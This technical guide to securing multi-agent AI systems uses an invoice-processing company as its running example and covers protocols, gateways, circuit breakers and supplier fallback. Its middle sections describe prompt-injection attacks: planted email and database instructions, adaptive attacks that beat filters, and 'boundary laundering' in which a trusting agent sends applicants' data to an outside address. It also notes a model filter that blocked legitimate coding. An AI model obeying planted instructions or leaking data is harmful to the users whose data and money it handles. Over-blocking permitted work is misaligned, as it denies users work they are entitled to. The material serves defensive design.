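More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to an April 2026 Linux Foundation figure that Identra cites, though an organisation can support the protocol without using it. Lin mentions a recent debate among developers about whether A2A solves a real problem or only adds another layer. It would probably only add a layer for the invoice company's own three agents, because the company controls all three and they exchange only two kinds of message. A2A would make more sense if many suppliers answered invoice questions through their own agents.

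### NIST's standards initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to help industry develop standards, support open protocols and fund research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines, work on removing barriers between protocols, and security tests that buyers could use to compare products. NIST began with a request for information on agent security and a paper on agent identity, and planned discussions from April about what was holding back adoption in particular industries.

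The clearest results so far are the ten principles for managing agents' identities, described earlier, which NIST published in October. They help a company decide who may use an interface, but they do not define the messages sent through it. NIST expects industry and open-source groups to write the protocols, so a company that needs a payment interface this year has to choose or write one itself.

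### When the connector fails

The best argument against interoperability is that a break-in at a shared connector can expose many companies. In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens for Drift, a sales chat product from the company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their other business software, and the tokens carried the permissions those customers had granted, so the thieves could reach many customers' data without breaking into each company.

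LiteLLM, a software package that was compromised in 2026, provides interoperability by giving developers one interface to many companies' models. Such a package may hold access keys for several model suppliers, and it runs with whatever access the surrounding program has. If an attacker alters it, every company that installs the altered version is at risk, however well it designed its own systems.

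Supporters of shared connectors can reply that home-made ones are often worse. If a thousand companies each write their own connection to a payment service, few will have experts to review it, and many will make the same mistakes. A flaw in a shared connector gets more attention, and one repair can fix it for everyone. This is a good argument against home-made connectors, but customers can still lose data before the repair arrives.

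A better response is to limit the connector's credentials as strictly as the agents' own, so that a compromised connector exposes less. The company can also approve specific versions of a package instead of installing every update automatically, and run the package in a sandbox with a short allowlist of network destinations, which keeps altered code from sending stolen keys elsewhere. MCP's rule that a token works on only one server also limits where a stolen token can be used. The rule would not stop a theft from a supplier that holds a valid token for each customer, so the limits on each token matter too.

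#### A gateway that stops everyone

The company's own gateway is also a shared component. If it is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes over 30 days. At 10,000 invoices a day, that would delay about 300 of the month's 300,000 payments. If the payment system is also unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time, and the two fail independently, the total downtime and the number of delayed payments roughly double.

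Running several copies of the gateway on different machines would reduce these delays. MCP's July version also makes it easier to run several copies of a server, because any copy can now answer any request without looking up a session. But copies of the same program share its bugs and usually its rules. If somebody accidentally removes the payment agent from the allowlist, every copy will refuse the agent's requests. The company should try each change on one copy before it updates the rest.

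A gateway that wrongly accepts requests is more dangerous than one that stops working. The gateway holds the agents' credentials, so an attacker who controls it can act as any of them. The weaknesses in IsolateGPT's hub suggest keeping models out of the gateway, so that instructions in a message cannot change its behaviour. The payment system enforces its own limits, so a compromised gateway could repeatedly request payments but could not exceed the daily cap or add a new bank account.

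When the gateway stops, it is safer to let payments wait and have a person handle any that are urgent. Staff will be tempted to connect the agents directly to the payment system until someone repairs the gateway, but that would remove the checks while nobody knows what has gone wrong.

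## Handling messages that are valid but hostile or wrong

A payment request can pass every check described so far and still be fraudulent or mistaken. The sandbox has to allow the messages the work requires, and typed fields can't show whether an amount below the payment cap is wrong, or whether the invoice-checking agent approved the payment because it followed instructions in an email.

The same gap exists wherever an agent has a permitted way to act. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a company that lets an agent send email. The sandbox will then also let through a plausible email that contains confidential data.

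Planted instructions and false results need different treatment. Each independent check reduces accidental errors, but an attacker can study the checks and keep trying until a message passes.

### Why a model can mistake data for a command

A language model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, but those marks are also text. Training teaches the model to use them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

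More training can't fully solve this, because the same sentence can be information or an instruction. "Please use our new account from November" is information if a user wants a summary of the mail, but an instruction if the user wants the agent to deal with it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that an agent cannot tell from text alone whether an adversary wrote it. They also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user doesn't name an action and leaves the agent to do whatever the content says.

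Many defences try to spot or weaken planted instructions by filtering incoming text, training the model to give that text less authority, or repeating the user's request after it. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using a program that rewrote its attacks after seeing which ones worked. One filter, PIGuard, had blocked every standard attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0 per cent of the time.

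Newer models resist attacks better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tried 949 attacks on agents using GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and none succeeded. They warn that stronger attacks might succeed. Even for the attacks they tried, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails containing such attacks would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

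It is unclear how often companies face such attacks. An SC Media article by a practitioner at the security company Sophos says the best-known cases are still research demonstrations. It also cites a Google study that found 32 per cent more malicious attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. The designs below assume that a model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and they limit the consequences.

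### The two-of-three rule

The "Agents Rule of Two" says that an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or data.
- It can change something outside itself, for example by sending a message or a payment.

An attacker generally needs to do three things: get an instruction into the system, reach something valuable and make use of it. This generalises the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication.

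In the invoice company's original arrangement, the mail-reading agent had all three properties. The new one looks better:

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | External action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-reading | Yes | Yes, the mailbox | No |
| Invoice-checking | Yes, details from the mail | Yes, the ledger | No |
| Payment | Depends on the messages it gets | Yes, the ledger and payment system | Yes |

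The payment agent breaks the rule if its messages contain text from an email. Typed fields cannot carry a written instruction, but a stranger may still have chosen their values. The rule also applies to only one agent at a time. Even if all three agents follow it, together they read email from strangers and send money.

It is therefore most useful as a quick test of a proposed design. SC Media acknowledges that people often want agents with all three properties, because an agent needs all three to read their data, understand outside events and act. For such an agent, the company needs either a person to approve its actions or a design that separates untrusted input from the agent's decisions.

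### One model plans and another reads

Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives only the user's request and other trusted information, and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks for some meeting notes to be summarised and sent to a named colleague. The privileged model generates a plan to fetch the notes, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary. It never receives the notes or the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes could distort the summary, but it could not add an action or change the recipient.

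The design is weaker when the action depends on something in the notes. If the user asks the agent to write to "whoever chaired the meeting", an attacker who edits the notes can choose the recipient without changing the plan.

### How CaMeL checks where data came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) closes much of that gap by keeping track of where every value came from. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) welcomed it as an advance because it treats models as untrusted parts of the system and doesn't ask them to police themselves. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

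1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan.
3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for a value of a particular type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their tags.
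5. Before each tool call, fixed rules examine the values and their tags, and allow or refuse the call.

In one of their examples, the plan finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting. The model writes the plan before anything reads the channel's messages, so an instruction planted in them can't add a step, but it might make the quarantined model return somebody else's address. The tag would show that the address came from the channel, and a rule that requires a trusted recipient would block the email. But the rule would also block the email if the address really were Bob's.

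The invoice company can avoid this problem by taking as little as possible from the email. Its plan could extract only the invoice number and take the amount from the ledger, as the payment system already takes the bank account from the supplier records. The rule for payments would require the amount and the account to come from the company's own records. A stranger's email could then influence which outstanding invoice the company pays and when, but not the amount or the account. If the email showed a different amount from the ledger, the invoice would go to a person.

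CaMeL checks its rules against one tool call at a time, while the plan is running. Some requirements concern the whole plan, such as a rule that every payment must be recorded in the ledger by the end. CaMeLoT, an addition to CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, maps the paths the plan could take and checks them before the first tool call. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the privileged model and requests a better plan. It simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

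### Information-flow labels

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which is much older than language models. A simple version uses two labels, U for untrusted and S for secret, and each value carries a set of them. When a program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both:

label(result) = label(a) ∪ label(b)

Each exit from the system accepts certain labels. A value may leave only if all its labels are on that exit's list.

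| Value | Labels |
|---|---|
| The company's fixed instructions | none |
| The invoice number from an email | U |
| The amount owed, from the ledger | S |
| Whether the email's amount matches the ledger | U, S |

Outgoing email might accept U but not S, so an email could not include the amount owed. The account field of a payment might accept S but not U.

Labels accumulate, so most useful values may soon carry both. A working system therefore needs exceptions, and these can let in mistakes. FIDES, another defence for agents, can let through values with only a few possibilities, such as yes or no, because an attacker can do little with them. That makes sense for many tasks, but a yes may be all it takes to get an invoice paid.

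*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language in which every exception is an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find. For instance, the invoice company could allow one exception after an ordinary program has matched an invoice number with an unpaid entry in the ledger. Garby and colleagues also used a computer to prove that the language's labels work as intended in any program written in it.

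CaMeL has no comparable proof, and researchers found gaps in its tracking. In one case, a secret could influence a value that CaMeL still treated as public. In another, the code that retries a failed plan lay outside the tracked part of the system and could reveal a secret one bit at a time. The second gap resembles the bill in Lampson's 1973 example, except that nothing limits how many bits can leak.

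### CaMeL's protection and its cost

AgentDojo, the usual test for these designs, gives an agent simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and plants attacks in the data. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. The table combines their results and adds those of a test in *SecureClaw* (2026) that covered all four kinds of task.

| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
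|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, rules off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| Garby and colleagues, rules on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (38%) |
| *SecureClaw*, adapted version | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |

Separating the models stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. The rules stopped the rest but made CaMeL fail at almost half the tasks it could otherwise complete. The low figure for CaMeL in *SecureClaw* needs some caution, because the paper presents a competing design, which completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and its test required changes to CaMeL's code. Garby and colleagues also have their own system to promote, but the two results point the same way. The attacks were also standard ones that did not adapt to the defence, although Ma and colleagues found that some designs that restrict an agent's actions also hold up against adaptive attacks.

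Garby and colleagues examined why the attacks failed and found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, a request for a list of recent transactions produces a plan with no step for sending money. A company whose agents follow short, fixed plans therefore gets much of the benefit without any labels.

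A fixed plan can still allow too much. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which gave control back to the attacker. CaMeL's rules blocked this attack when they were on.

Labels cannot settle cases where the user asks the agent to act on content that an attacker has replaced. Garby and colleagues' own agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both successes involved the same task. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent did as the user asked. CaMeL's developers recorded the same attack in their tests and regard it as outside what CaMeL is meant to stop. The invoice company faces this problem constantly, because a forged invoice needs no hidden instruction. The company can expose the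 forgery only by comparing the invoice with something the forger doesn't control, such as the purchase order.

Defences work less well when tasks are less predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several other defences on tasks that change as the agent works. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, completed about 80 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo but 53.4 per cent in the new test. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.9 to 9.0 per cent.

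Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are an extreme case, because the planner has to prepare for screens it will never see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents and kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. More branches also give an attacker more options. A false image on a web page could not add an action to the plan, but it could make the agent take a branch that the attacker preferred.

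### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a group of agents can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each agent. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, and a notification agent sent the summary. Someone had planted an instruction in the database.

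The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in a request to the notification agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted instruction. The notification agent sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague. The researchers call this "boundary laundering" and proved that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source of data, if a user can ask for one tool's result to go to another agent.

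The attack relies on trust between agents, which seems to be common. Chhabra and colleagues cite tests in which every agent was vulnerable to attacks through another agent, while 94.4 per cent were vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and named values, which the planner can use in its plan but cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags when they move to another agent.

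This was tested on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. With no defence, 12.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded on average, mostly against the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL reduced the figure to 0.2 per cent, and two-part messages reduced it to zero. CaMeL's data rules were off in all these tests, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that change a value without changing the plan.

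CaMeL itself caused most of the performance loss. On a second multi-agent benchmark, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the two-part messages lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These losses may therefore shrink as models improve.

*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) also separates the information in a message from permission to act on it. No attack succeeded in its AgentDojo test, and its agents completed 1,607 of 2,240 attacked tasks (72 per cent) securely.

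The company's typed payment request already resembles the second part of such a message. The first part should be an instruction that a person wrote in advance and no agent can change.

### Few products use these designs yet

An SC Media article published after April 2026 reports that no mainstream agent product, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. It therefore recommends sandboxing, separate credentials and human approval for now. Sophos has a commercial interest in security measures, but the loss of performance in the tests is an obvious reason for product makers to hesitate.

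*Operationalizing CaMeL* presents the design as a complement to sandboxing and a good fit for companies that cannot retrain the models they use. The invoice company can get much of the benefit from a simpler design because its agents always follow the same steps. A programmer can write the plan once, and the only model that reads email needs no tools.

### How errors grow between agents

A wrong result can spread without an attacker. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with the same tools and computing budget for each arrangement.

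Their most striking figures are for "error amplification", which was 17.2 for agents that worked separately and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, rather than how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Wrong answers could not have increased 17-fold, because the single agents already failed at 53.4 per cent of the tasks, and failing at all of them would be only 1.87 times as bad.

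The last column below divides each arrangement's average failure rate by that of a single agent.

| Arrangement | Error amplification (extra work) | Tasks completed | Failures compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, results combined unchecked | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator plus some debate | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
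| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that failures increase by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that error amplification did not significantly predict performance after they accounted for other features of the arrangements. The evidence suggests that combining agents' unchecked results is somewhat worse than using one agent, and that coordination or debate brings the failure rate back to about the single-agent level.

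The averages hide large differences between tasks. A group with a central coordinator completed 80.8 per cent more of the financial analysis tasks than a single agent, because its agents could research different parts of a question at once. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, every group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Paying an invoice also involves steps that depend on earlier ones, so the company has little reason to add agents to improve accuracy.

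Agents that checked each other's work reduced factual errors by 22.7 per cent on average, and by up to 31.4 per cent on financial tasks with structured numbers. Agents that worked separately made 4.6 per cent more errors than a single agent.

### The value of an independent check

Suppose that handling an invoice takes ten steps, that each has a 2 per cent chance of error and that any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of a clean finish is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times:

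0.98¹⁰ = 0.817, or 81.7 per cent

The chance of a spoiled result is 18.3 per cent, about nine times the chance for a single step. Under the same assumptions, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a general limit: *n* parts can fail at most *n* times as often as one part.

Now add a check after each step that catches 80 per cent of errors, and suppose the company corrects every error it catches. The remaining error rate is 0.4 per cent per step:

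0.996¹⁰ = 0.961, or 96.1 per cent

This improvement depends on the checker's misses being independent of the errors. Suppose half the errors come from invoices that the checker misreads in the same way as the first model, perhaps because both take a European decimal comma for a thousands separator. The checker catches none of those errors and 80 per cent of the others, which is 40 per cent overall. A test with randomly planted errors would still give it a score of 80 per cent.

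| Check after each step | Error left per step | Clean finishes | Spoiled invoices per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 81.7% | 1,829 |
| Catches 22.7%, the average for agents checking each other | 1.55% | 85.6% | 1,443 |
| Catches 80%, but shares half the errors | 1.2% | 88.6% | 1,137 |
| Catches 80%, with independent misses | 0.4% | 96.1% | 393 |

Shared errors nearly triple the number of spoiled invoices. If the checker shared all the errors, the company would be back at 81.7 per cent and would probably trust the results more than before. An attacker can deliberately create much the same situation by sending only invoices that the checker is likely to pass.

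Catching errors also creates work. With the independent check, about 15 per cent of invoices, or almost 1,500 a day, would have at least one error to correct.

An agent's review of its own answer is a weak check, because models cannot reliably correct themselves without outside feedback, according to research cited by Huang and Zhou (2026) in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. They describe three kinds of checker: the same model with different instructions, another model, and a tool such as a calculator or a set of tests. In work they cite, critics that used tools consistently outperformed models that only criticised themselves. Using another model helps less than it might seem to, because models from different makers often make the same mistakes.

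A good check uses different evidence as well as a different method. The invoice company has several available:

- An ordinary program adds up the lines of the invoice and compares the total with the purchase order.
- The warehouse's record shows whether the goods arrived.
- The ledger shows whether the company has already paid.

None of these relies on the email or on a model's reading of it, although each can be wrong, for example if the warehouse recorded the wrong delivery. In the AI Village case, where agents spent days looking for a contact list that did not exist, a similar check would have required the messages or web pages the contacts came from. Another agent's statement that the list existed was not independent evidence.

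Checks should come before any step the company can't reverse. Someone can fix a wrong figure in a draft in a few minutes, but the company may never recover a mistaken payment.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a program that stops requests to a component when too many have gone wrong. It keeps one faulty component from feeding bad results to the others, or from receiving an endless series of retries. A typical one works like this:

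1. It lets requests through and counts the failures.
2. When failures pass a limit, it blocks further requests and alerts someone.
3. After a delay, it lets a few requests through as a test.
4. If these succeed, it returns to normal. Otherwise it keeps blocking.

Crashes and timeouts are easy to count, but a wrong answer looks like a success. The company therefore has to count something related to wrong answers, such as invoices that do not match the ledger. Suppose it normally sends 2 per cent of invoices to a person for this reason. It would expect four such invoices in a batch of 200, and could stop the payment agent when a batch contains 12 or more.

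If mismatches are independent, this breaker would trip by chance about once every 25 days at 10,000 invoices a day. If a fault raised the mismatch rate to 10 per cent, the breaker would stop payments in the first full batch about 98 times out of 100. A batch takes 29 minutes at that daily volume, so some bad payments might go out before the breaker trips.

A fault can also lower the mismatch rate. A checking agent that starts approving everything would produce no mismatches, and a breaker that trips only on high rates would not stop it. The company should therefore also stop payments after, say, 500 invoices in a row without a mismatch. At a normal rate of 2 per cent, the chance that any given batch of 500 has no mismatches is about one in 24,000.

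Neither limit will catch a single forged invoice, because one invoice barely changes the rate. Circuit breakers suit faults that affect many messages, so the cap on each payment still has to limit the damage from a single forgery.

When a breaker stops payments, the invoices should wait in a queue. For the test in step 3, a person should compare the first few results with the original documents, because a payment may be wrong even if it goes through without an error message. The company also has to protect the breaker from misuse, because an attacker could halt all payments by sending enough mismatched invoices. It makes sense to count invoices from unknown senders separately from those of known suppliers.

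### Separate resource pools

Separate resource pools stop one busy or faulty component from using up what the others need. Engineers call these pools bulkheads, after the walls that keep a leak in one part of a ship from flooding the rest. Each component gets its own share of memory, processor time, network connections or requests to a model, and cannot use the others' shares.

Suppose the company's model supplier accepts 60 requests a minute, and each of the three agents normally makes about seven. Somebody then sends 10,000 junk emails in an hour. If the agents share the 60-request limit, the mail-reading agent would need almost 170 requests a minute and could crowd out the other two. Urgent payments would wait behind junk mail, even though every message was valid and no agent had exceeded its permissions.

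The company could reserve 30 requests a minute for the mail-reading agent and 15 for each of the others. The checking and payment agents would then continue with the invoices they already had. But the mail-reading agent would need more than five and a half hours to work through the junk, and new invoices would be stuck in the same queue. Giving known suppliers their own queue, with perhaps 20 of the 30 requests, would let the company keep processing most new invoices. Somebody could forge a supplier's address to get into that queue, so the mail server should verify the sender's domain first.

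Reserving requests for each agent leaves some capacity idle. On a quiet day, the payment agent would use fewer than half of its 15 requests while the mail-reading agent might run short. Letting agents borrow unused requests would reduce the waste, as long as the system returned them as soon as the agent they were reserved for needed them.

Huang and Zhou recommend adding request and spending limits around the sandbox and network restrictions, so that each layer restricts what gets past the one inside it. A spending limit also stops a loop in which two agents keep sending each other valid but pointless messages. If each exchange costs two cents and the agents complete one a second, the bill reaches $1,728 in a day. A $50 limit would end the loop after about 42 minutes.

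## Keeping a second model or supplier ready

A circuit breaker can stop a faulty model, but invoices then go unprocessed until the model works again or is replaced. The invoice company's agents also depend on outside model suppliers, which can have an outage, withdraw a model or end a contract. Interoperability shortens these interruptions only if the company has already prepared and tested a replacement.

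### How companies lost access in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary outages usually last hours. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network and disrupted its services for much of the day. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. That failure interrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, even though competing companies run them.

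Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for much longer. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it was disabling Fable 5, and the related Mythos 5, for every customer. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic did this because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

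Buying Fable 5 through several clouds did not help, because the suspension also applied to the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia warns that using several clouds does not protect a company from an order aimed at the model's maker. But Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer who had tested one of them could have switched without changing supplier.

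A supplier can also end a contract. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It gave the longest notice the contract provided for, about eleven weeks, but immediately stopped giving Cursor new models.

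The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without naming a new end date. On 2 December, OpenAI announced an agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds its more capable Astra model. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement also strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. Customers who had prepared to leave did some unnecessary work, but they could not have known that in August.

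Cursor itself was in a fairly strong position because it already offered other suppliers' models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) cites an estimate by Cursor's co-founder that OpenAI accounted for about 5 per cent of its model traffic. Developers who relied on OpenAI could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but this would have restored only chat and agent requests, not autocomplete or background agents. They also had no say in the contract between Cursor and OpenAI. The invoice company should ask which models its software suppliers depend on, and what happens if those models become unavailable.

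Planned retirements are much more common and easier to prepare for. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice before removing these models from its API. After the shutdown, requests for them return an error. For some retirements, Google redirects requests instead. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to a newer model from 1 December 2026. The customer's program keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost change. For payments, an error is safer than a response from an untested model under the old name.

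The table shows which backup would help with each kind of loss.

| Loss | Same model, another cloud | Another model, same supplier | Another supplier's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud outage | Yes | Only if it runs on another cloud | Only if it runs on another cloud |
| An outage of the supplier's own service | Yes, if the cloud runs its own copy | Usually not | Yes |
| A government order against one model | No | Yes | Yes |
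| Retirement of one model | For a while, if the cloud keeps it longer | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier ends the contract | Only under a separate contract | No | Yes |
| A network service that they all use fails | No | No | No |

A company can also download an open model and run it on its own server. This would protect the company against every loss in the table, but it would have to pay for graphics processors and for people to maintain them, and the model might not do the work as well.

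### Why a matching interface is not enough

Even models from one supplier can need different settings. TecAdmin notes that GPT-5 accepted "minimal" as a reasoning setting, while the newer GPT-6.1 Terra does not. Terra also supports tool calls only through OpenAI's newer interface. A developer can find the errors these differences cause in a few minutes, but differences in judgement take longer to find because the replies look normal.

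Refusals can change what a customer gets from a model even when its name and interface stay the same. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had added a stricter filter that sometimes blocked legitimate coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic notified the user. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a group called BridgeMind repeated its coding tests and found that the debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified the result, and the drop probably reflects the filter more than the model, but a customer would still notice it.

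Older models were also worse at resisting planted instructions in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. A company that keeps an older, cheaper model as its backup may therefore be easier to attack during an outage.

Users also notice changes in style. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes social media complaints that GPT-6 summarises too much. Such complaints are weak evidence about quality, but a model that shortens everything could easily drop a line from an invoice.

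The price may change too. According to TecAdmin, moving from GPT-5 mini to OpenAI's suggested replacement quadruples the input price and raises the output price by 150 per cent. TecAdmin recommends testing a smaller model first for routine, high-volume work, which would include most invoice checking.

### Preparing the switch

The company can prepare in five steps:

1. Send every model request through one interface that the company controls. A small adapter for each supplier translates the request, and a single setting names the model to use.
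2. Keep the prompts, tool descriptions, access rules and agent memory in the company's own files.
3. Build a test set from real work and run it on both models.
4. Decide in advance when to switch, who makes the decision and when to switch back.
5. Rehearse the switch with real invoices.

The gateway already handles the agents' connections, so it can also provide the interface in step 1. It should record which model produced each answer so that investigators know which model to test when something goes wrong.

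Step 2 is easy to neglect because suppliers offer convenient places to store prompts and tests. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that a workflow is not portable if its prompts and tests work only through one provider. OpenAI scheduled its stored-prompt service, agent-building tool and test dashboard for retirement on 30 November 2026. Customers who kept their only copies there had to move them before that date. A company that has trained its own version of a supplier's model should also keep the training examples, because OpenAI retires these customised versions along with the original model.

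#### The test set

The invoice company could start with 1,000 past invoices for which people have confirmed the correct outcome. It should add difficult cases, such as duplicate invoices, decimal commas, forged amounts and emails with planted instructions. For each model, it should record wrong approvals, wrong rejections, refusals, badly formatted replies, time and cost.

A backup model needs a separate limit on wrong approvals, because it may have better overall accuracy than the main model and still approve more bad invoices. Even if it rejects all 300 forged invoices in a test, its true rate of wrong approvals could be about 1 per cent, since a model with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of rejecting all 300.

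The company should repeat the test when a prompt, a tool or either model changes. It also needs to check which replacement the supplier currently recommends. TecAdmin's list of 13 November gives GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but its later article gives GPT-6.2 Sol. A customer who had just tested GPT-6.1 Sol might have had to start again.

#### The switching rule

The gateway could switch models automatically in an outage, if more than half of an agent's requests fail for five minutes. A person should decide whether to switch over quality, because a rise in mismatches may come from a change in the invoices rather than the model. The gateway should return to the first model only after that model has worked for, say, two hours. Otherwise, an unstable service could make the agents switch back and forth all day.

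If a model refuses or times out once on an invoice, the company should send that invoice to a person instead of switching models. If a single failure triggered a switch, an attacker who could cause a failure could choose which model reads the next email, and would choose the weaker one.

If the first model stops halfway through an invoice, the backup model should start that invoice from the beginning. The payment system will not pay an invoice twice, so a repeated request does no harm. If the backup model has not passed the test for a task, the work should wait, since most suppliers can wait a few hours to be paid.

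#### Rehearsals

The backup could handle 5 per cent of the work, or 500 invoices, every day. This would reveal expired credentials and gradual changes in quality. The company should also run entirely on the backup for one day every few months, because a small daily share will not show whether the second supplier's request limit is high enough for all three agents. Together, the agents make about 21 requests a minute.

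Preparing a backup supplier adds security risk because it puts three more connections on the allowlist, one for each agent, and gives a second outside company access to the contents of the invoices. The backup supplier's contract and credentials need the same care as the first supplier's.

### How much downtime a second supplier prevents

Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a company that uses only one of them loses about 43.8 hours a year. If the suppliers fail independently, the chance that both are down at any moment is:

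0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

That comes to about 13 minutes a year. But the Cloudflare outage showed that competing suppliers can fail together. Engineers estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which they first used for nuclear plants in the 1970s. It divides each component's downtime into two parts. A fraction, β (beta), comes from causes that disable both components at once, and the rest is independent. If each component is down a fraction *q* of the time, then:

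both down ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the shared downtime. The second is the chance that two independent failures happen to overlap. With *q* at 0.005 and β at 0.1:

0.0005 + 0.0045² = 0.00052

This is about 4.6 hours a year, or 21 times the independent estimate. The table also shows how many invoices would be late if the company handles 10,000 a day.

| Downtime with a shared cause | Both suppliers down, per year | Late invoices |
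|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 91 |
| 1% | 39 minutes | 272 |
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 1,899 |
| 50% | 22 hours | 9,148 |
| All | 43.8 hours | 18,250 |

A second supplier is still worth having when 10 per cent of the downtime is shared, because it prevents about nine-tenths of the interruptions. A third supplier with the same shared cause would prevent only another 11 minutes of downtime a year. The company would do better to look for the shared cause, which might be a cloud region, a network service or its own gateway.

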